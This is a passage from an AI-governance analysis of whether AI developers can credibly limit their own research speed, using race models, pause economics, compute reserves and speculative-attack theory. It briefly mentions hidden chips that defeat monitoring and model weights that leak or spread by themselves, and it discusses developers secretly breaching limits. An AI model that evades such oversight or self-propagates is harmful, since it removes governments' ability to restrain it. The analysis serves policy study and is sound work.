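When one developer out of three holds back, it gets less than a third of the benefit, even though its rivals slow down somewhat. In other cases, rivals may not slow down at all. When one developer holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with three or more developers, the race among the rest also becomes closer, so a month's head start changes the odds by more and each rival has more reason to hurry.

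When one developer in an even race makes a slight cut, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N−2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers, the rival always slows. With three, rivals slow only if the prize makes up more than half of the industry's value. That threshold rises to two thirds with four developers and three quarters with five. In Gan's main scenario, Π/B equals N(N−2), so a slight cut by one developer doesn't change the others' speed, and only deeper cuts slow them.

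The table's figures and the payoff formula give a rough estimate of how much a developer loses by limiting itself. A developer that keeps to 10 percent research finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from 33 to about 19 percent. But it is also more likely to survive, so its payoff is only about 2 percent lower than in the full race. A developer that keeps to 0.06 percent finishes four years late with about a 1 percent chance of the prize, and its payoff is a fifth lower than in the full race.

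The gain from cheating is larger than these losses because the rivals have slowed down by then. If the developer had promised 0.06 percent and secretly returned to 50 while its rivals stayed at 35, its payoff would rise by nearly half. Doing the same from a 10 percent limit would raise its payoff by only about 6 percent. This gain is G in the condition for keeping a limit, and in this scenario it is much larger for a strict limit than for a mild one. Penalties large enough to hold a developer to a mild limit might therefore be too small to hold it to a strict one.

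In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that some rules that restrain the leading country make its own programme safer but raise the risk to the world as a whole if the country behind keeps racing.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan says the inputs describe a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody measured κ. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research and chose the κ that produces that share. The 8.3 percent therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but not whether real competition is that strong.

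The result is smaller if the estimated danger is lower, but it does not reverse. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing developer accepts each month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction that a common rule requires. The common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 4 percent.

The calculation fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ makes developers settle at the assumed 50 percent share. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure and V drops. Takeoffs this short are a real possibility, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, developers race at the maximum speed for takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, so short takeoffs undermine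 the 50 percent assumption but don't weaken competition.

Unproductive safety research is a more serious problem for anyone who favours limits, because in this model a limit is worth having only if developers learn something useful while it lasts. The main scenario assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause left the risk above about 49 percent, no value of κ would fit. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

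Each developer also picks one research share for the whole period and cannot change it. The model therefore cannot represent a two-week pause, a leader that slows down until its lead runs out, or a developer that responds to its rivals' actions.

### Rivals that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they advance at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, and a growing danger once it goes above. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which for equally capable firms means advancing together along the threshold.

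The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1−g)(α−β), neither firm will stick to pacing. If it is above (1−g)α, racing cannot continue forever, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these thresholds, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

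One of their examples sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, with an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm slightly ahead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If both then pace, they stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the firm has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make slowing down a mistake. Gan's developers have fixed research shares, so they cannot reach the better outcome by reacting to each other.

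This cooperation depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing, but AI developers usually have models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. If one firm secretly races while its rival paces, it builds a lead of L × (1−g) before the rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If models stay hidden for four months and safety advances at half of top speed, the secret racer gains the equivalent of two months' work at full speed. In the middle range of danger, firms keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

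*Racing to Ruin* examines firms that stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, then beyond a certain point in the race, one firm's stop makes the other want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-sustaining, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out in time. Racing also becomes self-sustaining if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that even with fairly good information, each firm would rather stop second.

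### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume calculating, profit-maximising firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead put people in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. Each round, they chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

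Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The more often the winner had played Unsafe, the more likely the setback was, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average. Both of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent and people facing 60 percent both chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Participants' general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

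The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis after those predictions had failed. A participant whose opponent had just played Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of doing the same. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After playing Unsafe themselves, however, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

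The experiment also lacked the shared catastrophe central to the economic models, since a setback hurt only the winner. Volunteers playing for a few pounds may not behave like company boards. But if developers also copy their rivals, rules that loosen in response to rivals, as OpenAI's can, would reinforce the habit. Participants copied Safe moves too, which is some encouragement for a developer thinking of being the first to accept a limit.

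### Whether restraint can pay

A developer might gain from restraint in ways that Gan's payoff formula leaves out, most obviously by serving customers more. A developer that cuts research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute can give customers 85 percent instead of 45. This earns it nothing in the model, but a real company could sell the extra capacity for as long as customers still wanted its older models.

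Developers have already committed large sums to compute. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that investors who funded rapid development will not let the companies slow down. This is a strong reason to doubt a limit that leaves chips idle, but a weaker reason to doubt a limit on training alone, because the developer could still use its chips to sell access to existing models. Investors may also be counting on revenue from future models, however.

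Trust could also help a developer that keeps its limit. In the model the prize depends only on arrival dates, but hospitals, banks and governments may prefer a supplier that has shown it can stop. By inference from Gan's formula, a reputation that doubled a developer's odds against each rival would make up for about nine months' delay, roughly the delay caused by the 10 percent limit. Nobody has shown that a reputation for restraint has that large an effect. Such a reputation gives a developer a reason to keep its limit only if customers would find out about a breach and leave.

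More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026). A developer that wants to recruit such people has some reason to look careful. But the signatories asked for tools that would apply to every developer, and signing a statement is much easier than leaving a job. Some signatories, including Amodei and Pachocki, help run the competing companies.

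Restraint might also change what rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that speeds up gains less of an advantage than it hoped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. Both points weaken the case for racing, but a single developer can't create a mutual pause on its own.

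The best argument for going first is that it might lead to a rule for everyone. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule more than triples each developer's payoff. Even the strictest unilateral limit, which reduces the developer's payoff by a fifth, would be worth trying if it added about a one-in-twelve chance of an immediate common rule. With the lower estimate of the danger, it would have to add a chance of nearly one in three. These figures, too, are inferences from Gan's formulas.

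But a developer can campaign for such a rule without limiting itself, so only the added chance of a rule that comes from its own restraint should count. The little evidence so far is discouraging, since the White House accord followed OpenAI's September pause within days but set no limit on speed.

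## The lead, spare compute and outside leverage that support a limit

While a developer is not advancing, its lead shrinks by up to a month for every month that passes, and its money dwindles unless customers keep paying. Outsiders can also lose their leverage over the developer. Any of the three can run out before the limit is due to end.

### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers draw much of their progress from American work, and they would have less to copy if that work stopped. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use methods that American researchers found first.

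Other sources give quite different estimates. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap in model performance "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These claims can all be true, since a percentage on a test doesn't convert into months and the November figure describes what may happen next. But Anthropic's promise to pause lasts only as long as its lead does, so anyone relying on such a promise would want a much better estimate than these.

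They are also estimates for whole countries. A company's lead over its domestic rivals is usually shorter, judging by Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone also doesn't get the extra months that the AI Futures Project allows for a national halt, because the other American laboratories keep producing models and methods that everyone else can learn from. The United States might be able to stop for a year and stay ahead, but these differences suggest that one company might manage only three or four months.

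A pause can sometimes protect a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies cannot yet keep out foreign state hackers, so if a company races to a very capable model, China may steal it almost immediately. If the company slowed its capability research and sped up its security work, it might have a larger lead when the most capable models arrived. This argument is plausible when the threat is theft, but better security would not stop a domestic rival from training its own models.

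### Paying for a pause

Idle chips earn nothing and lose value as better ones come out. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project suggests would have companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which keeps revenue coming in. But a developer could use the pause to generate training data for later, or buy such data from a customer that had generated it with the developer's models. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. The developer's engineers could also keep making models cheaper to run during the pause.

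A developer that sells all its compute to customers during a pause also learns less about safety. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, some safety knowledge comes from watching models in use, and the rest requires chips, so this developer learns at half the normal rate. Investors would find this kind of pause easiest to tolerate, but it does the least for safety. The developer learns 2.16 times as fast as normal if it moves its capability research compute to safety research, and 2.74 times as fast if it puts every chip into safety. Returns diminish, so twenty times the usual safety compute less than triples the rate of learning.

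### Promising both a cap on danger and a cap on delay

Gan's main question in that paper is whether a regulator can guarantee at once a ceiling on the hazard of catastrophe in any month and a limit on how many months late any stage of capability may arrive. This deadline represents the lead over rivals, and it covers every stage because a rival could overtake at any of them. Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules. Much the same arithmetic would apply to a single developer that made both promises voluntarily.

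The numbers come from the scenario behind Gan's model of the race, in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. A lead of 12 months allows 30 months in all. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or slightly less than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in any one month. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month merely from being in operation. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
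2. Safety research has to shrink the hazard by that factor. Halving it 5.8 times is enough, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The whole job therefore takes at least 17.2 months (the product before rounding), which fits within 30.

The third step is the weak point because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan inferred the rate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 34 months, and the laboratory cannot keep both promises on any schedule because it cannot acquire the knowledge any faster. The break-even point is 0.57 of the assumed productivity (17.2 divided by 30).

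The joint promise therefore needs a lower bound on productivity. A guarantee has to hold in the bad cases too, so the developer must be able to rule out every productivity below 0.57. If productivity could be anything down to zero, the developer could not safely promise any deadline together with a ceiling tighter than the final model's raw hazard. It could make both promises in good faith and discover halfway through that it had to break one. In one of Gan's simulations, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling uses 12 months of lead at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter.

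Productivity of at least 0.57 of the assumed value is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that every chip goes to safety research for 30 months, leaving none to build the next model. Gan tests a workable plan called "learn-then-replay". The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed and gives all its remaining compute to safety research. With this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Gan's results don't show whether it could keep both between 0.57 and 0.69.

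Gan assumes a lead of twelve months. Shorter leads in the same formulas give the following figures, where 1 is the productivity Gan assumes.

| Lead | No plan works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |

Gan's plan fails with a lead of three or four months, which is probably typical for one American company, even if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. Another plan might succeed. These figures also overstate a lone developer's prospects, because its ceiling does not reduce the danger from its rivals.

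The plan also relies on safety knowledge from early models to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need higher productivity than assumed, even with a full year's lead.

The most cautious version of the plan gives customers nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the service's value over the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years, because compute and model quality are so much higher by the end. If the assumed productivity is right, the laboratory could instead learn for seven and a half months and then give customers about 39 percent of its compute. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half over the first two. Gan measures value to customers rather than revenue, but a developer's income would presumably follow a similar path, and few companies could ask their investors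 to wait that long.

### Compute that accumulates during a pause

Learn-then-replay works because compute keeps growing while the laboratory waits. After a year's wait, capability research needs an eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half, which frees three eighths for other work. If the laboratory keeps safety research at the usual 5 percent during the replay, the plan needs a productivity of 1.08 instead of 0.69, so how it uses the surplus can determine whether it can keep its promise.

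The same chips would also speed up a breach. Suppose a developer pauses at the start of the takeoff period and then puts half of its enlarged stock into capability research, as it did before. Gan's formulas imply these times:

| Length of pause | Time from restart to the end of the takeoff period |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 6 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months |

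A year's pause delays the finish by only about five months, which helps a developer that means to wait for its release clause but works against a holder. A regulator that needs eight months to discover and stop a breach has plenty of time at the beginning, but after two years a developer could finish before the regulator acted. The gain from a breach, G, rises because it arrives sooner, while the chance of punishment, p, falls. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the same effect between countries, and adds that time runs out faster when the two countries are more alike. If the same is true of companies, time would run out faster among the leading American laboratories than between the United States and China, because the laboratories resemble each other more than the two countries do.

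It is less clear whether a fast restart is also more dangerous. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. A pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the laboratory waits while its model is weak and fairly harmless, then passes quickly through the levels at which just running a model is dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability instead. But Gan assumes that each advance is equally risky at any speed. If hurrying makes advances more dangerous, the catch-up could cancel the benefit of an early pause.

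The AI Futures Project worries about unused compute in long international pauses, calling it "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. It has proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's compute in that event. It thinks unused compute matters less in a domestic slowdown, which would probably last about a year at most.

The temptation to break the limit also depends on how the developer uses its spare chips in the meantime. This is an inference, but a developer loses nothing by diverting idle chips, while diverting chips that serve customers means cutting off paying users, who would notice. Safety research is the best use of the spare chips, but chips assigned to it may also be the easiest to divert secretly, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

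The surplus may turn out smaller than in the model. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but a developer with a strict limit might order fewer chips, or lenders might not finance them. The developer might equally buy more chips to regain its speed within the limit.

### How governments could lose their leverage

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. In the regime Barnett considers, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could still use existing models. Barnett lists 15 developments, in four groups, that would make this harder or impossible.

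| Group | Examples | Barnett's view of whether governments could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Smuggled or hidden chips; chip factories in many more countries; tricks that defeat monitoring | Difficult, except for the tricks |
| Training thresholds | Training spread across many small clusters; more efficient methods | Difficult for the first, almost impossible for the second |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, or its weights leak or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
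| Politics | Dependence on AI; lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; reluctance to punish | Dependence is difficult to reverse, the others are reversible |

Barnett mainly argues that training a model is much easier to control than using it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster with a few chips can run it. Its weights are easy to copy, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch far more hardware, and they can't confirm that every copy is gone even if the developer has deleted them all.

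That undermines one penalty, forcing a developer to delete a model it trained in breach of its limit. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Whoever holds the leverage therefore shouldn't count on deletion to remove the developer's gain, and has to catch the developer before training ends or make the other penalties larger.

Governments may also not notice when their chance has gone. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should start early with fairly cheap measures, such as tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated. This is sensible, but the same argument about invisible thresholds could have been used to justify acting immediately in any year, and Barnett gives no dates or probabilities from which to judge the urgency. The case for starting early rests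 mostly on the measures being cheap and also useful for milder policies.

Many of these dangers concern worldwide control, which is a bigger job than holding one American company to its promise. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and the AI Futures Project believes the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. As of late 2026, a lack of political will limits this leverage more than a lack of means does. By Barnett's ratings, a lack of will is the less serious problem. Governments can still change their minds after an accident, whereas leaked model weights can't be recalled.

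A company's growth can weaken outside leverage over it. As government offices, hospitals and banks come to rely on its models, shutting it down would hurt them as well. The company will also have more money for lobbying. Barnett notes that large investments, including the data centres now being built, already assume that AI will keep improving, so restraint becomes more expensive even before anyone benefits from those improvements.

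### A publicly run compute reserve

Outsiders can gain leverage by owning the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments buys most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then resells them or rents out time on them at a rate it chooses. The American government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'.

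The reserve might review the evidence every six months. If it decided that AI was moving too fast, it could, for example, fill only half of each order and keep the other half until at least the next review. It could also announce what evidence of safety it wanted before releasing the rest. Meanwhile, it could recover some of its costs by renting the chips out for graphics or less risky AI projects.

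The main alternative to a reserve is a quota on how many chips manufacturers may produce each year. A quota is simpler, but it would raise prices, turn powerful chipmakers against the policy and discourage them from building factories. New factories take years to build, so governments that lifted the quota couldn't expect more chips soon, whereas a reserve keeps factories busy and chips available.

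By inference, a reserve would suit a pre-committed limit rather well, because the compute accumulated during a pause would belong to the reserve's holder, and the developer couldn't use it to breach the limit. A reserve would also slow every buyer at once, which matters because, according to the 2024 report, other companies would not necessarily match one company's pause. But developers would keep all the chips they already have, and those may be enough for a breach.

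The drawbacks are serious. Governments would have to spend a great deal in advance on chips that lose value in storage, and their buying would probably push up prices. The sums have grown since 2024. As a rough indication of scale, Rosenbacke and colleagues put Anthropic's recent compute agreements at up to $517 billion, though such agreements cover more than chips. A reserve that released two years' chips at once could also cause the surge it was meant to prevent.

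The largest objection is that a few officials would control the speed of an entire technology, and could favour friendly companies or give in to pressure from the whole industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observes that societies rarely give policymakers such power, and leaves open whether they should in this case.

### Why a party that is growing stronger cannot easily promise restraint

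Suppose a developer says it will accept outside control later, when its models are more dangerous. By then it will also be more powerful. Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers two states, one of which is about to become stronger. Both would rather settle than fight, since fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. But the rising state can't commit to accepting a modest share once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may then attack while its odds are still good, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

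This can happen because no third party can enforce the deal, even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Peaceful bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In a simple version, let q be the rising side's present chance of winning a fight, Δ the amount by which that chance is about to increase, and d the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If the declining side fights now, it can expect (1 − q)(1 − d) of the prize. If it waits, the rising side will demand as much as it could win by fighting later, which leaves 1 − (q + Δ)(1 − d). Provided both sides care mostly about the long run, the declining side fights now if

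**Δ(1 − d) > d**

Applying this to a developer and a regulator is an inference, and the figures here are invented. Suppose Larch and its regulator disagree about who controls the pace of Larch's research, and a full legal and political fight would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Larch would have a 30 percent chance of winning that fight today and a 60 percent chance in two years, once more of the economy depended on it. If the regulator fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, of what is at stake. If it waits, Larch will be able to demand 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, leaving the regulator with 0.52, so the regulator does better to fight now. If Larch's chances were to rise only to 50 percent, waiting would leave the regulator with 0.60, and it would have no reason to start a fight.

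Larch could promise the regulator 0.60 in two years, and both would prefer that to a fight today. But the regulator has little reason to trust that promise, because by then Larch could insist on keeping more for itself. Sudden shifts in power are the hardest to handle. When power shifts slowly enough, the side gaining it can compensate the other with concessions along the way, but a fast takeoff might not leave time for them.

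A developer that has stopped at its limit can also be in the declining state's position. If a rival is about to catch up, the rival's promise to slow down once it is level has the same weakness. The developer then has a reason to break its own limit while it is still ahead, even if the rival has not broken any promise.

The comparison with war is limited because companies are subject to governments and courts that can enforce agreements. An enforceable contract or a statute would solve Larch's problem, as long as the law stayed stronger than Larch. But governments also have a commitment problem. Powell notes that one Congress cannot bind the next, so a developer may doubt that a regulator will keep its side of a bargain. Patell and Guest argue that a country needs to offer its rivals less reassurance when they are unsure that AI will give it overwhelming power. A regulator that was similarly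 unsure about Larch might have somewhat less reason to act at once.

Fearon's analysis suggests two remedies. If the declining side could commit itself to fighting later rather than giving in, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now. For a regulator, this might mean a law that imposes penalties automatically. Alternatively, the rising side can give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they compensated each other for gains in territory. A developer could do this by letting somebody else hold the chips it accumulates during a pause. Other people might believe the developer because it would be giving up its most useful asset.

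## How the expectation of shrinking reserves can end a limit early

When a developer stops at its limit and its rivals carry on, others can estimate roughly when its lead will run out. A rival, investor or regulator who expects the limit to fail in December has reason to prepare in October, and if enough of them do, the limit may fail in October. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in governments that try to hold a price steady with a limited stock of gold or foreign currency. Applying their results to AI developers is an inference throughout this section.

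### Why a reserve can vanish overnight

*Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) considers a government that promises to sell gold from its stockpile at a fixed price. Dentists, jewellers and electronics firms gradually use up the gold. While the price stays fixed, nobody else has a reason to hold any, but everyone knows the price will rise once the stockpile is gone.

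If the government sold its last ounce of gold in the ordinary way, the price would jump the next day, and anyone who had bought just before the jump would make a large profit overnight. Speculators would therefore buy a day early, which would empty the stockpile a day early. It would then be profitable to buy the day before that, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day.

Speculators buy the whole stockpile at once when it falls to a critical size. The market price then starts at the official price and rises no faster than the interest rate, so there is no overnight profit to be made. If they had bought sooner, when the stockpile was larger, the market price would have dropped below what they paid. Salant and Henderson concluded that a government that tries to hold down the price of any exhaustible resource in this way will eventually face such an attack. If its stockpile starts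 below the critical size, the attack comes as soon as it announces the policy.

Krugman (1979) applied the idea to currencies in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*. A government that fixes its exchange rate has to buy its own currency from anyone who wants to sell, using a reserve of foreign money. In the usual crisis, the reserve declines gradually, and then a sudden attack takes the rest "generally well before" the reserve would have run out.

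### The date of the collapse

Robert Flood and Peter Garber found a simple formula for the date in 1984. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, set out the model in full. A government covers its budget deficit by creating money, and its central bank spends reserves to buy the extra money back so that the exchange rate stays fixed. The symbols are:

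- R₀, the reserve at the start;
- μ, the amount of new money the government creates each month, and therefore the monthly loss of reserves;
- D, all the money the government has created in this way, which is D₀ at the start;
- s, the price of foreign money in home currency, so that a rise in s means that the home currency has lost value;
- β, the amount of home currency people want to hold for each unit of s when they expect s to stay the same; and
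- α, the amount by which they cut their holdings for each unit that they expect s to rise per month.

If nobody attacked, the reserve would last R₀/μ months. The actual date follows in four steps:

1. While the rate is fixed at s̄, people want to hold βs̄ of home currency. The supply at the start is R₀ + D₀, so s̄ = (R₀ + D₀)/β.
2. After a collapse there are no reserves, so the supply is just D. It grows by μ a month, s rises by μ/β a month, and people hold less because they expect the rise. The exchange rate is then s = D/β + αμ/β².
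3. The attack comes when this floating rate equals the fixed one. Speculators who attacked sooner would overpay for the reserves. If they all planned to attack later, any one of them could profit by going before the rest.
4. By month t, D has grown to D₀ + μt. Setting the two rates equal gives (D₀ + μt)/β + αμ/β² = (R₀ + D₀)/β. Multiplying by β and cancelling D₀ leaves μt = R₀ − αμ/β.

The collapse therefore comes at

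**t\* = R₀/μ − α/β**

Flood and Kramer write it equivalently as (R₀ − αμ/β)/μ. The central bank still has αμ/β in reserve when the attack begins, which equals the amount by which people cut their holdings of the currency once they expect it to lose value.

An AI developer's reserve might be its lead. Suppose Larch stops with a 12-month lead, which then shrinks by one month every month. Suppose also that Larch loses four months of lead when staff and rivals expect the limit to end, because staff then take their knowledge elsewhere and rivals speed up. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

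| Months since Larch stopped | Lead if the others wait | Lead if they act now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 8 | 4 months | None |
| 10 | 2 months | None |

In the formula, R₀ is 12, μ is 1 and α/β is 4, so the limit fails in month 8 instead of month 12. Anyone who planned to act in month 11 would worry that others would act in month 10, and anyone who planned to act in month 10 would worry about month 9. This reasoning stops at month 8, because before then Larch would still have some lead left after everyone had acted. A run on the limit happens when holders act early because they expect the limit to fail, and so make it fail sooner.

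If the run removed only two months of lead, the limit would last until month 10. But a single American company probably has a lead of only three or four months, and a run that removed four would end the company's limit on the day the limit began. A run may remove less from a shorter lead, so this is more a warning about the direction of the effect than a prediction of its size.

Larch might also give up before its lead reached zero. Central Banking's *Currency crises and foreign reserves* reports that the IMF economist Piti Disyatat has questioned the usual assumption that a government defends its currency until the reserve is empty. The same reasoning applies with a higher stopping point, but the date comes sooner. If Larch refused to let its lead fall below two months, a run that removed four months of it would succeed in month 6.

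### When belief alone is enough

In these models the reserve was going to run out anyway, and the attack only made it happen sooner. In 1984, Obstfeld argued that a fixed exchange rate that could have lasted forever may also collapse, simply because people expect it to. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, based the argument on the harm speculation does to the government. If people expect a devaluation, interest rates rise and people lose jobs. The government may then devalue to stop the job losses, although it would have kept the old exchange rate if everyone had trusted it. Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, attributes the problem to the combination of a government that cannot commit and many small speculators.

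The same thing could happen to Larch if expectations change G, its gain from breaking the limit. Suppose its expected loss from a breach is $1.75 billion. While people trust the limit, G is $1.5 billion and Larch keeps its promise. If people come to expect a breach, rivals hurry and staff leave, so Larch loses more by waiting and G rises to $2.5 billion. Larch then breaks the limit, so people's initial belief turns out to be correct in both cases.

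Whether this can happen depends on the size of the reserve. Suppose Larch has two rivals, and each can remove two months of its lead by speeding up at some cost to itself:

- With more than four months of lead, the limit is safe, because Larch still has a lead even if both rivals speed up.
- With two months or less, the limit is doomed, because either rival can end it alone.
- Between two and four months, the limit falls if both speed up and survives if neither does. A rival that expected the other to hold back would not want to pay for speeding up alone.

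Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, replied that the middle range matters less than it seems. In that model, x is the gap between the official exchange rate and the rate the government would otherwise choose. The constants a and b measure how much harm comes from the gap itself and from the public's expectation of a devaluation, and C is the damage to the government's reputation if it gives in. The government keeps a rate that the public trusts if (ax)² is less than C, and gives up a rate that the public distrusts if ((a + b)x)² is more than C. With invented values of a = b = 1 and C = 9, no attack can succeed while x is below 1.5, and the government gives up the rate even without an attack once x passes 3. Between 1.5 and 3, the outcome depends on whether the public expects a devaluation.

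But if everyone knows that x will keep growing past 3, the same backward reasoning applies as in the gold model, and the crisis comes as soon as x reaches 1.5. If x has only an even chance of growing in the next period, the middle range shrinks but doesn't disappear, and the crisis has to come by the time x reaches 2. *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2000) also gives both causes a role, with underlying conditions determining whether a crisis will happen and beliefs determining when.

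Larch's lead normally shrinks while it stands still, so its position looks more like that of a currency in certain decline than that of a permanently healthy one. The length of the limit therefore matters a great deal. In the example with a 12-month lead, a limit that ends in month 7 never reaches the danger point. If the limit is due to end in month 10, the lead would never run out by itself, so the backward reasoning has no starting point. But a run could succeed between months 8 and 10, and whether it happened would depend on what people expected each other to do.

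Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that the middle range can also disappear when speculators have slightly different information. Suppose each holder has its own imperfect estimate of θ, the share of holders that would have to act early to end the limit. Acting early costs c, and it brings a gain of 1 if the limit does end. A holder at the borderline between acting and waiting doesn't know whether most others have seen better or worse news than it has. In a simple version of the model, it therefore treats every share of holders acting, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that at least θ of them act is 1 − θ, so it acts if 1 − θ is greater than c. As the errors in the estimates become very small, the limit falls whenever

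**θ < 1 − c**

If acting early costs a quarter of what a successful run brings, the limit falls when fewer than three quarters of the holders are enough to end it. Raising that cost to three quarters lowers the threshold to a quarter of the holders. Many of the limits that fail in this model would have survived if no one had acted early, but the model gives a definite threshold, and anything that makes acting early more costly lets more limits survive.

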